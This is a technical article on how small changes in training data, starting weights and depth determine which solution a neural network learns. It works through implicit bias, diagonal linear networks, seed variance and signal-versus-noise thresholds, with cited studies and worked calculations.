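# How small changes in training data change what a neural network learns

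## What counts as a solution, a small change and a switch

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Networks in practical use often have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights match the examples equally well. Two networks that give the same outputs on every training example can still give different outputs on other inputs. Which network training produces depends on the examples, the training procedure and, in part, chance. Sometimes a very small change in the examples leads to a different kind of network.

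### One training set, two rules

An English verb in the present tense agrees with its subject, as in *the zebra swims* and *the zebras swim*. Suppose a network has to learn this from sentences like *my zebra by the yak swims*. The verb agrees with its subject, *zebra*, and also with the nearest noun before it, *yak*, because both nouns are singular. If the verb agrees with both nouns in every training sentence, two rules explain the whole training set. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, call them AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-RECENT. The rules give different verbs only for a sentence like one that starts *my zebra by the yaks*, where the first gives *swims* and the second gives *swim*.

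The training procedure contains nothing that would settle the matter directly. A loss function measures how badly the network does on the training examples. For numerical outputs a common choice is the average squared error,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where θ stands for all the weights together, f_θ(xᵢ) for the network's output on example i, yᵢ for the right answer and n for the number of examples. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats one step many times:

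θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old).

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and the step size η sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction. L is computed only from training examples. A network that perfectly follows AGREE-SUBJECT and one that perfectly follows AGREE-RECENT both make no errors on the ambiguous sentences, so the loss does not favor either rule.

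The starting weights are random, and so is the order of the examples, since most training computes each step from a small random batch. A single number, the seed, determines these random choices. Two runs on the same data with different seeds are random samples from the same distribution of possible results.

Both rules score 100% on an in-distribution test, made of new sentences of the ambiguous kind. On an out-of-distribution test, made of sentences like the one with the yaks, AGREE-SUBJECT scores 100% and AGREE-RECENT scores 0%. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found that models with nearly equal in-distribution scores can differ widely out of distribution. They further trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a final classifier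 and in the order of the examples. In distribution, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs that swap subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"), they scored between 0% and 66.2%.

### Weights, function and rule

"The two networks learned different things" can mean that they differ in their weights, their function or their rule. A difference in one of these need not imply a difference in the others.

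Take the weights first. A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

a sum over its neurons, where wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of neuron j, aⱼ its outgoing weight and σ a fixed nonlinear function. Swap neuron 3 with neuron 7 and the list of weights changes, but the sum stays the same. Ten neurons allow 3,628,800 orderings, all with one function. With the common choice σ(z) = max(0, z), known as ReLU, one can also double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weight, again with no effect on any output. These rearrangements can be far from cosmetic on the inside. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that two networks with exactly the same function can have internal activity patterns whose similarity structures are nearly uncorrelated.

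At the level of functions, two networks can agree on all the training data and still compute different things. XOR is the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has only four training examples. Here are two ReLU networks with two neurons each:

- g(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both g and h get all four examples right, but at the point (0.5, 0.5), g gives 1 and h gives 0. Gradient descent also finds solutions that differ in this way. Theiss and colleagues ran it from random starting points and obtained six distinct two-neuron solutions to XOR, in two families that compute different functions.

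A rule is a short description that accounts for the outputs over a whole class of inputs, so it is coarser than a function. Two networks can both follow AGREE-SUBJECT even though their functions differ because they give *swims* slightly different probabilities. If "rule" means the method of calculation, networks can also give the same answers by following different rules. In modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, a researcher can check that two networks answer every possible input correctly. Yet *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two different procedures inside such networks. Both place the numbers a and b on a circle, but the "Clock" networks add the two angles, while the "Pizza" networks average the two positions.

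These may not be two separate rules. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the right answer is the one the sets have in common. In this view, the networks differ in detail but use the same algorithm at a more abstract level. Anyone who claims that a network changed its rule therefore has to specify the level of description.

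Whether two networks behave the same can also depend on the time step at which their outputs are compared. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares a network of four units, each of which reads the other three, with a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. After two time steps, the chosen output matches the input with probability 0.578 in both networks, from each of the 16 starting states. After one step, the corresponding outputs differ substantially.

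No single measurement covers all this. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, point out that comparing behaviour misses mechanisms that only act out of distribution, while naively comparing weights counts reordered neurons as a difference. Comparing internal activations helps, but it also gives only a partial view, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). In the agreement case, the out-of-distribution score identifies the rule well, but only because the experimenters fixed the candidates beforehand. A score of 50% fits neither candidate, and a training set may well allow other rules that nobody listed.

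### Which changes to the data, and how small

Four kinds of change matter in what follows, and each has its own yardstick.

- A feature can become stronger or weaker. A feature is any property of the input that helps to predict the answer, and its signal strength is its size relative to the noise or to a competing feature. A move from 0.99 to 1.01 times the strength of a rival is small on this scale.
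- The data composition can change while the number of examples stays fixed. The natural measure is the share of examples that change type. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, vary the share of one sentence type, and separately count the distinct grammatical structures in the set as a measure of diversity.
- The training set can grow or shrink. Here the relative change is what counts: 100 more examples double a set of 100 and barely register in a set of a million.
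- One example can change, by a flipped label, say, or by outright replacement. This alters 1/n of the training set, or 0.002% of a set of 50,000.

The composition of training data can also change without adding any new type of example. In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) trained networks on sentences where each verb had 30 permitted subjects, and the r-th most frequent subject appeared with probability proportional to 1/r^α. They varied α in steps of 0.1. Under this formula, raising α from 1.4 to 1.5 increases the share of a verb's most frequent subject from about 41% to about 44%, and all 30 subjects remain possible.

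A change that is small by one of these measures can be large by another. Shifting the mixture by one percentage point in a set of 50,000 sentences replaces 500 of them, far more than altering a single example. So "a tiny change in the data" is vague unless the writer names the measure.

An adversarial example is a test input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained network gets it wrong. The weights θ stay fixed, and the comparison is between f_θ(x) and f_θ(x + δ) for a small alteration δ. This is easy to confuse with the effect of a small change to the training data, which changes the weights while the test input stays fixed. A network could be sensitive to one kind of change and robust to the other.

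### Implicit bias

If many solutions fit the training data and training still reaches some of them far more often than others, the fit alone can't explain which one it reaches. The implicit bias of a training method is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, even though nothing in the loss favors them. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the cases where mathematicians can state this bias exactly, and two of them show why it matters so much for small data changes.

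Suppose every training example is either (1, s) with label +1 or (−1, −s) with label −1. Each coordinate is a feature that predicts the label perfectly, and s is the strength of the second feature relative to the first. A linear predictor labels an input (x₁, x₂) with the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With infinitely many choices of w₁ and w₂, it labels every example correctly.

When gradient descent trains w₁ and w₂ directly on the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, the direction of (w₁, w₂) approaches that of the maximum-margin solution. This solution has the smallest w₁² + w₂² among those whose output has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1 on every example. Here it is w = (1, s)/(1 + s²). Changing s from 0.99 to 1.01 moves w from about (0.505, 0.500) to about (0.495, 0.500), so the predictor uses both features before and after the change.

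If each weight is the product of two trained numbers, the model becomes what Vardi calls a linear diagonal network, of depth two. It can represent exactly the same predictors, but the implicit bias is now towards the solution with the smallest |w₁| + |w₂|, which is (1, 0) when s is below 1 and (0, 1/s) when s is above 1. With this bias, the same change in s, from 0.99 to 1.01, replaces a predictor that uses only the first feature with one that uses only the second.

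This clean jump occurs in the limit of very long training. Vardi notes that if training of a diagonal network stops at a fixed accuracy, and the starting weights were large, the bias is of the first kind. The scale of the starting weights is therefore part of the training method, along with the architecture and the optimiser. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two optimisers: stochastic gradient descent, the small-batch version of the procedure above, and Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step for each weight. Stochastic gradient descent tends to learn simple features, while Adam tends to learn a richer set. Adam did better on six benchmark datasets in which some features predict the label only by accident.

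Implicit bias matters only where the data leave a choice. The agreement task gives direct evidence for this. On ambiguous sentences, a network whose computations followed the correct grammatical tree of each sentence reached a median of 94% on the out-of-distribution test, against 4% for a comparable network that read word by word. McCoy, Frank and Linzen then added examples that settled the question, in favour of AGREE-SUBJECT in one training set and of AGREE-RECENT in another. The tree network learned either rule with 99% accuracy and the word-by-word network learned either with 91%. (They speak of "inductive bias", a wider term for anything in a learner that favours one generalisation over another.)

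### When a change counts as a switch

A switch occurs when a change in the data that is small by a stated measure produces a solution that is of a different kind at a stated level. The diagonal network above meets this definition because a 2% change in s makes the predictor rely on a different feature. The plain linear predictor does not, because its weights change only gradually.

Any score that only records right or wrong can make a gradual shift look like a switch. Suppose the plain predictor gets the input (1, −1), where the two features conflict. Its output is about +0.005 at s = 0.99 and about −0.005 at s = 1.01, so the predicted label flips and accuracy on inputs of this type jumps from one extreme to the other, even though the solution has barely moved. It therefore helps to look at the size of the outputs, or at the weights, and to try several values of s on both sides of the supposed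 jump.

Averages over runs mislead in the other direction. Suppose ten runs at some setting of the data have a mean out-of-distribution accuracy of 50%. Each network might get half the sentences right, or five might follow one rule and five the other. Qin and colleagues found the second, bimodal pattern among the runs that settled down, with clusters near 0% and 100%. The mean can then rise smoothly as the data change, even though no network lands in between, because the data change the probability of each solution. I'd still count that as a switch if the probability goes from near 0 to near 1 over a small range, but not if it rises gradually over the whole range.

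The remaining alternative explanation for an apparent switch is variation between seeds. If half of all runs on a dataset learn one rule and half learn the other, two runs on that dataset will differ half the time. Someone who trained one network before a data change and one after it would see an apparent switch just as often, even if the change had no effect. The BERT runs, which ranged from 0% to 66.2% on identical data, show that this is a practical problem. The remedy is to train many seeds on each version of the data and compare the two sets of results.

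Part of the spread in test error between seeds is noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this noise from real differences in performance, using 1,000 runs each of the base and large versions of BERT on a paraphrase recognition task. For the base version, the test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated variation in true performance was only 0.21. For the large version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the spread was real.

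The claim that two models differ in kind is more credible when a second type of evidence supports it. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 BERT models by their weights, putting models together if a path of low loss connected them. These groups were essentially the same as the groups based on out-of-distribution scores.

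Adding or removing one training example generally changes the shuffle, even with the same seed, so training goes through the examples in a different order from the first batch on. Comparing two such runs mixes the effect of the example with the effect of the order. Separating the two effects requires repeating the comparison over many seeds.

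## Theory: how training picks between two features of nearly equal strength

The diagonal linear network described above swaps one feature for the other when s passes 1, but only in the limit of very long training. A simpler problem makes it possible to follow the whole process, from the starting weights to the final ones. Take a regression task with a single training example, in which two features are present at strengths a and b and the right answer is 1. A linear predictor fits the example exactly when

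a·w₁ + b·w₂ = 1.

The solutions form a straight line in the plane of (w₁, w₂). They all give the same output on the training example, but on an input with only the first feature, at strength 1, the output is w₁, which could be any number. A second example with the strengths in a different ratio would determine both weights, so any training method that fits both examples would reach the same solution.

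The numbers given below for this example are direct calculations from the formulas. They don't come from a published experiment.

### Two ways of being small

One way to choose among the solutions is to take the smallest, but the answer depends on how one measures size. The L2 norm is √(w₁² + w₂²), and the solution with the smallest L2 norm is

w = (a, b)/(a² + b²).

For a = 1.01 and b = 1, the weights are about (0.500, 0.495). Swapping the strengths swaps the weights, so each changes by only 0.005.

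The L1 norm is |w₁| + |w₂|. A unit of either weight adds the same amount to the norm, but a unit of w₁ adds a to the output and a unit of w₂ adds b. The solution with the smallest norm therefore puts all the weight on the stronger feature, however slight its lead. For a = 1.01 and b = 1 the solution is (0.990, 0), and swapping the strengths gives (0, 0.990). When a and b are exactly equal, every mixture between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same L1 norm. The solution with the smallest L2 norm always uses both features, because adding to a weight increases the norm more when that weight is already large. An instability theorem covers this kind of jump more generally for sparse methods, which prefer solutions with few non-zero weights.

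Neither norm appears in the loss, so it remains to work out which of these solutions, if either, gradient descent finds.

### How the weights grow at depth one, two and three

We can write each weight as a power of a trained number, w₁ = u₁^D and w₂ = u₂^D. This corresponds to a D-layer diagonal network whose layers all start with the same weights. When the weights are positive, D changes only how they grow.

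Let e = 1 − a·u₁^D − b·u₂^D be the remaining error and ½e² the loss. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then gives

du₁/dt = D·a·e·u₁^(D−1) and du₂/dt = D·b·e·u₂^(D−1).

Both equations contain the same factor e. It drops out if one measures progress by the accumulated error s, the integral of e over training time, instead of by time itself:

du₁/ds = D·a·u₁^(D−1) and du₂/ds = D·b·u₂^(D−1).

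As a function of s, each feature's weight grows independently of the other's. The two features interact only by determining when s stops increasing, which happens once they together fit the example. The weaker feature keeps whatever weight it has at that point.

At depth one, u₁ grows by a·s and u₂ by b·s. Their growth is proportional to the feature strengths, so training from zero leads exactly to the smallest-L2 solution.

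At depth two, growth is exponential: u₁ = u₀·exp(2as), where u₀ is the starting value. The ratio of the weights is w₁/w₂ = exp(4(a − b)s). With u₀ = 0.001 and a 1% gap between a and b, training stops when 4s is about 13. The ratio is then only exp(0.13) ≈ 1.14, and the weights end at 0.530 and 0.465.

At depth three, the reciprocal 1/u₁ falls linearly from 1,000 at rate 3a. For a = 1.01 and b = 1, 1/u₁ falls at a rate of 3.03 and 1/u₂ at a rate of 3. u₁ and u₂ start equal, but by s = 300, u₁ is 0.0110 and u₂ is 0.0100, a gap of about 10%. By s = 329, u₁ is more than four times u₂. Training stops at about s = 329.7, with w₁ = 0.989 and w₂ = 0.0008.

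The table gives the final weights of the stronger and weaker features when every u starts at 0.001 and the weaker feature has strength 1.

| Gap in strength | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.500 and 0.500 | 0.503 and 0.496 | 0.881 and 0.118 |
| 1% | 0.500 and 0.495 | 0.530 and 0.465 | 0.989 and 0.0008 |
| 10% | 0.498 and 0.453 | 0.718 and 0.211 | 0.909 and 0.000001 |

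(The 0.909 in the last row is simply 1/1.1, the full weight needed to fit the example with the stronger feature alone.)

Even at depth three the final weights are a continuous function of a and b. The changeover happens within a narrow range of strengths, and the starting value sets the width of that range. At the end of training,

1/u₂ = (1 − b/a)/u₀ + (b/a)/u₁.

The weaker feature ends up with a tiny weight if the first term is large, which requires a relative gap much larger than u₀. If all weights start at 0.1 instead of 0.001, with the same data and depth, a gap of 1% is small by comparison. The final weights are then 0.548 and 0.446, and the switch no longer occurs.

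Smaller starting values help much less at depth two. Reducing u₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 only moves the result from 0.530 and 0.465 to 0.563 and 0.431. A 99-to-1 split at a 1% gap would require a u₀ of about 10⁻¹⁰¹, which is too small to store as a standard 32-bit number.

### Close contests depend on the seed

Now suppose the features start with different weights, u₁ at c₁ and u₂ at c₂. At depth three, 1/u₁ would reach zero at s = 1/(3·a·c₁), and 1/u₂ at s = 1/(3·b·c₂). The feature whose reciprocal reaches zero first ends up with nearly all the weight, and this is the feature with the larger product of strength and starting weight. A 2% larger starting weight therefore more than makes up for a 1% disadvantage in strength.

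The same rule follows from a more general analysis by Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, which covers a class of linear networks that includes diagonal ones. For regression from very small starting weights, training minimises an L1 norm in which each weight is divided by its relative starting size to the power D − 2, where D is the network's depth. At depth three, this favours the feature with the largest product of strength and starting weight. At depth two, the power is zero, so the relative starting sizes have no effect, though only in the limit as the starting weights approach zero.

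Random starting weights therefore make the switch gradual across many runs. Suppose each starting weight is 0.001 times an independent, normally distributed factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 5%. At depth three, the stronger feature then wins in about 56% of seeds when the gap is 1%, and in about 91% when it is 10%. Within individual runs, one feature still ends up with much more weight than the other, and at the 1% gap the losing feature keeps a weight above 0.1 in only about one seed in a hundred.

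For any one seed, the outcome switches abruptly from one feature to the other when the strength ratio a/b equals c₂/c₁. Because c₂/c₁ varies between seeds, the average over seeds changes smoothly. The chance that the feature with strength a prevails rises from 5% to 95% as a/b rises from about 0.89 to 1.12. Real networks can show a similar bimodal pattern, as in the grammar experiments of Qin and colleagues.

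Depth-two networks behave differently under the same 5% spread. At a 1% gap, the stronger feature's weight lies between about 0.46 and 0.60 in 95% of runs, so the runs form a single cluster and there is no switch at either level.

Starting weights also usually vary by more than the 5% assumed here. Practitioners commonly draw them from a distribution centred on zero, so one weight can be several times the size of another. If the sizes of c₁ and c₂ followed such a normal distribution, the stronger feature would win at depth three in only 50.3% of seeds at a 1% gap and 53% at a 10% gap. It would have to be about seven times as strong to win in 91% of seeds. The effect of the starting weights may be smaller in wide networks, where many neurons could learn each feature, because the best of many starts varies less than a single start.

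### Starting scale and depth in the published theory

The two-feature example is a special case of a well-studied model. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, write each weight as u₊^D − u₋^D, so that weights can be negative and the network's output starts at zero. If all the u's start at α and training fits the data, they show that for D = 2 gradient flow reaches the solution that minimises

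Σ α²·q(wᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4. For large z, it grows like |z|·log|z|, which is nearly linear. If α is large, the final weights are small relative to α², and training minimises the L2 norm. If α is very small, the weights are large relative to α², and training minimises the L1 norm in the limit. With only one training equation, the formula makes each weight proportional to sinh(ν·strength), with the same ν for both. Apart from a negligible negative term, this is the exponential growth derived above.

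The large-start limit is the "kernel regime", in which a network behaves like a linear model whose features stay fixed throughout training. In the opposite "rich" regime, the features change. The regime can greatly affect what a network learns from limited data. When only r out of d inputs matter, the L1 solution needs on the order of r·log d examples to generalise well, while the L2 solution needs on the order of d.

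Woodworth and colleagues also prove that the L1 limit is the same for every depth of two or more, though deeper models approach it much faster. The starting weights may have to be exponentially small at depth two, but polynomially small weights are enough from depth three. This matches the table, in which depths two and three differ far more than depths one and two.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) analyzes a model in which features don't compete for the same target. Each weight has its own target value, and the weights with larger targets grow first. The paper gives bounds on how small the starting weights must be for one weight to get most of the way to its target before the next has moved much. If one target is 1% larger than the other, and the first weight must reach 90% of its target while the second is still at 10%, the bounds require a starting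 value of w below about 10⁻⁸⁷ times the smaller target at depth two. At depth three, the threshold lies between about 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁷ times that target, which corresponds to a u between roughly 0.0005 and 0.005 for a target of 1. The second weight can still grow later in this model, because its own error remains. It ends up unused only if the first weight already fits the data, as in the single-equation example.

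A switch also depends on the network's architecture; depth and small starting weights are not enough. Yun and colleagues prove that a fully connected linear network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, approaches the smallest-L2 solution as its starting weights shrink, whatever its depth. For the single equation, this solution is (0.500, 0.495), with no jump. The first layer can undo any rotation of the inputs, so the architecture does not single out w₁ and w₂ as separate candidates, and the network can learn the combined direction (a, b). A diagonal network gives each input its own chain of multiplications, which makes the features compete. Linear convolutional networks with full-length filters, which apply one shared pattern at every position, favour solutions that are sparse in frequency, so there the competition would naturally be between two frequencies of similar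 strength. To apply the theory to a real network, one has to know which components grow separately, and this is usually not obvious.

A typical network may also show sharp selection only weakly, because it occurs at the far end of the rich regime. In experiments with deep nonlinear networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard starting weights put a network at the edge of the kernel regime. In the models they analyse, widening the network by a factor of k acts like multiplying the starting scale by √k. Making the starting weights tiny is not a simple fix, because training slows near the all-zero point, a saddle where the gradient vanishes. In the example with u₀ = 0.001, the accumulated error needed to fit the data is about 3.3 at depth two and 330 at depth three.

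### Finite steps and random batches

The theory extends from gradient flow, which is an idealisation, to real step sizes. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) prove for any depth that gradient descent and its small-batch version converge if the steps are small enough. The weights they converge to solve the same kind of minimisation problem as under gradient flow, but with altered starting weights. The alteration depends on the whole path of training and vanishes as the step size goes to zero. At depth three or more, the starting weights help decide which feature prevails, so changing the step size could plausibly change the outcome when two features are very close in strength.

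Random batches also have a systematic effect. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, model stochastic gradient descent at depth two as gradient flow with added noise. The solution is the one that noise-free training would reach from smaller starting weights, so it is closer to the L1 solution. Each starting weight shrinks by a factor of

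exp(−2γ·m·∫L dt),

where γ is the step size, m the mean square of that feature over the training set and ∫L dt the loss accumulated over training. Slower convergence therefore means sparser solutions. In their test problem, with 40 examples and 100 features of which five mattered, stochastic gradient descent generalised better than plain gradient descent at every starting scale shown. In the single-equation example this effect is absent, since every random batch would contain the same example.

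### Maximum-margin classifiers

In classification, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the weights never settle at a finite value and the theory describes the direction they approach. For a plain linear classifier, this is the direction of the maximum-margin solution introduced earlier. Its margin γ, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example, is 1/‖w‖₂.

This solution varies continuously with the data as long as some linear classifier still labels every example correctly. Suppose every example moves by at most ε. The old w gave every example an output with the right sign and a size of at least 1. After the move, the size is still at least 1 − ε/γ, so the slightly longer vector w/(1 − ε/γ) meets the same conditions on the moved examples. With a margin γ of 0.1 and an ε of 0.001, this vector is about 1% longer than w. The smallest possible norm has therefore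 hardly increased, and the same argument in reverse shows that it has hardly decreased. Only one vector meets the conditions with the smallest L2 norm, and any vector that nearly meets them with nearly that norm must be close to it, so the old and new solutions are close together.

This argument holds only when ε is much smaller than γ, so a classifier with a very thin margin can still change a lot. It also covers only small movements of examples, not flipped labels. A flipped label can make the classes inseparable, and then no maximum-margin solution exists.

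Only some deep architectures keep the smooth behaviour. According to Vardi's survey, fully connected linear networks also approach the L2 maximum-margin direction if the loss goes to zero. Training a diagonal network of depth k instead favours a small Σ|wᵢ|^(2/k), which is the L1 norm at depth two. At depth three the exponent is 2/3, so when two features are nearly equal, using only the first and using only the second are both local minima, even though the stronger feature gives a slightly smaller sum. Yun and colleagues prove convergence only to a stationary point of this minimization problem, which does not rule out a run settling on the weaker feature.

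*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) points out that the influence of the starting scale on a diagonal classifier disappears with enough training, unlike in regression. That can take impractically long. For a plain linear classifier, Vardi gives the distance to the maximum-margin direction after T steps as roughly 1/log T, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. The limit of infinite training may therefore be a poor guide to a network trained for a realistic time.

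### Competition between components in other models

The growth law of the example, du/ds = D·a·u^(D−1), also appears outside diagonal networks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* that many analyses with small starting weights reduce to dx/dt = a·x^P. A useful feature amplifies its own weak initial signal, and each neuron develops almost independently because the network's output is still negligible.

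Training also picks between features in a statistical problem, the search for several hidden directions in a noisy multi-way array of numbers. Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024), in *Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA*, show that training recovers the directions one at a time. As in the depth-three example, the order depends on both the strength of each direction, here its signal-to-noise ratio, and how well the starting point happens to align with it. Once one estimate aligns closely with a direction, the competing alignments become small. For training with infinitely small steps, *Permutation recovery of spikes in noisy high-dimensional tensor estimation* (2024) gives an example with signal-to-noise ratios of 3, 2 and 1, where training recovers the first two directions but loses the third in the noise.

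A nonlinear network learning modular addition starts with some signal at many frequencies, each corresponding to one way of placing the numbers on a circle, but only a few survive training. Over many randomised trials, *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) found that frequencies with larger initial signals or larger initial gradients were more likely to survive. It also varied the initial signal of a chosen frequency and tracked how often that frequency survived, which is better evidence than correlation alone. However, these experiments changed the starting weights, not the data.

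Training proceeds differently with standard starting weights because the network's output is substantial from the first step. Zhou and colleagues study a two-layer network that has to learn a sum of r terms, each depending on a different direction in the input. They prove that the network first fits the average output, then finds the subspace that contains the r directions, and finally separates the individual directions. After the first stage, the total squared size of the weights is nearly fixed, so some components can grow only if others shrink, much as in the Lotka–Volterra equations for competing species. Unhelpful components shrink here, whereas the weaker feature in the two-feature example only stops growing.

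The proof uses a slightly modified gradient flow, but ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages in a run with 100 input dimensions, 20 target directions and 250 neurons. All 20 directions matter equally in this problem, and the network learns them all. So the result supports competition as a mechanism under ordinary conditions, but it does not show that a small change in strength would make the network learn a different function.

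*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) isolates how the starting weights affect which neuron learns a feature. A ReLU neuron's input and output weights can be rescaled without changing its function, but the rescaling changes how fast the neuron can turn towards a new direction. Wang starts eight neurons with identical functions and gives them one feature to learn. If all eight have the same balance of input and output weights, they share the feature equally. If one has a much larger output weight relative to its input weights and the other seven have the opposite imbalance, that neuron learns the feature and the contributions of the others fall to zero. As the fast neuron fits the target, it removes the error that would have driven the rest. The shared factor e has the same effect in the two-feature example.

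Both of Wang's networks converge to exactly the same function, so the switch is only in the weights and no test of the outputs could detect it. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, unlimited data and a starting direction within 60 degrees of the target. In experiments with two competing features, changing only the balance of the weights also changed which neuron learned which feature.

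### What the models omit

In the two-feature example, each input coordinate is already a feature. Real networks have to build their features from pixels or words, and how easy a feature is to build may matter more than its strength. The example also has no noise and no cases in which the two features disagree. Even a few such cases can rule out one of the features.

The derivation also omits weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero throughout training, and adaptive optimisers such as Adam, whose separate step sizes interfere with the growth rates that determine which feature training picks. Early stopping would matter too, because at depth three nearly all the separation between the features happens in the last tenth of the accumulated error. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut themselves describe simplified models of this kind as far from what people use in practice.

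Most of the general theorems also assume that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, generally violate this assumption. Vardi notes that their implicit bias is not well understood, so the theory does not predict whether or where such a network would switch from one feature to the other.

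## Theory: thresholds in signal strength and sample size, and what stability theorems guarantee

In the two-feature example, both features really did predict the answer. A large network can also fit each training example through some accidental detail of that example, which doesn't help with new inputs. Whether the network learns the shared pattern or the accidental details depends on how strong the pattern is and how many examples share it.

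### Learning the signal or memorising the noise

In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) analyse a network whose inputs each consist of two patches, as in a much simplified image. Each patch is a list of d numbers. One patch is +μ or −μ, depending on the label, where μ is a fixed vector called the signal. The other is random noise, different for every example and unrelated to the label. The network can fit its training set either by learning the signal or by memorising the noise.

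When d is much larger than the number of examples n, the noise patches are nearly orthogonal to one another, so a network can use each patch to identify its example. A network that has learned μ labels new inputs correctly, while one that has learned only the noise patches does no better than chance. These two solutions therefore score differently on an ordinary in-distribution test, whereas AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-RECENT do not.

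The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of μ divided by the typical length of a noise patch. The network applies a set of filters to both patches and raises the positive part of each response to a power q, which must be greater than 2. The result has two halves:

- If n·SNR^q is large enough, gradient descent from small random weights learns the signal, and both the training loss and the test loss become very small.
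- If n·SNR^q is small enough, gradient descent memorises the noise. The training loss again becomes very small, but the test loss does not fall below a constant.

To see where this product comes from, consider how a filter's response x to a patch grows early in training. For the signal and for a single noise patch ξ, it grows roughly as

dx/dt ∝ ‖μ‖²·x^(q−1) and dx/dt ∝ (1/n)·‖ξ‖²·x^(q−1).

The factor 1/n appears because every example pushes the filters towards μ, but only one pushes them towards any given noise patch. The responses follow the same growth law as the diagonal network, with q in place of the depth. Each starting response is also proportional to the length of the patch. Apart from common factors, the response to the signal therefore takes off after a time 1/‖μ‖^q and the response to a noise patch after n/‖ξ‖^q. As in the two-feature example, the network learns whichever takes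 off first, so it learns the signal if n·(‖μ‖/‖ξ‖)^q is greater than 1.

For q = 3 the product is n·SNR³. Halving the SNR divides SNR³ by eight, so the network needs eight times as many examples. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the boundary lies at about 1,000 examples for an SNR of 0.1 and about 8,000 for an SNR of 0.05. A 1% loss of signal strength raises the number of examples needed by about 3%.

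Cao and colleagues call this a sharp phase transition, but the theorem does not prove a jump. Both conditions hold only up to logarithmic factors, and the theorem gives no good estimate of the test loss in the band between them. If these factors came to 10 on each side, the product would have to grow a hundredfold to cross the band. At q = 3, that means a signal 4.6 times as strong, which is far too large a change for the transition to count as sharp. The transition could well be much narrower in practice, but showing this would take an experiment or a finer proof.

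The theorem also requires the patch dimension d to be very large. For q = 3, d must be at least of order m⁴n⁴, where m is the number of filters per class and n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, each patch would need more than 10¹² numbers. The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU networks, which have q = 1.

It also covers training only up to a time fixed in advance. Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, point out that the proof method relies on this early stopping. They remove the time limit for a related problem with inputs nearly at right angles to one another, and find that all training examples end up with the same margin relative to the size of the weights. Their result does not establish whether a network learns a signal or memorises noise.

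### When more data stops a network from fitting every point

In the problem above, the training loss is close to zero on both sides of the boundary. In regression with noisy labels, a larger training set can lead to a solution that no longer fits every example. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study the case where each label is a linear function of d inputs, β·x, plus random noise. A wide enough two-layer ReLU network could fit every training point, noise included, but they prove that gradient flow from small starting weights does not find such a solution if the number of training examples, n, is at least of order d³·log d, however wide the network is. Training instead converges to nearly the same function as ordinary least squares, the linear predictor with the smallest squared error on the training set. The sample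 size at which this begins is called the optimization threshold.

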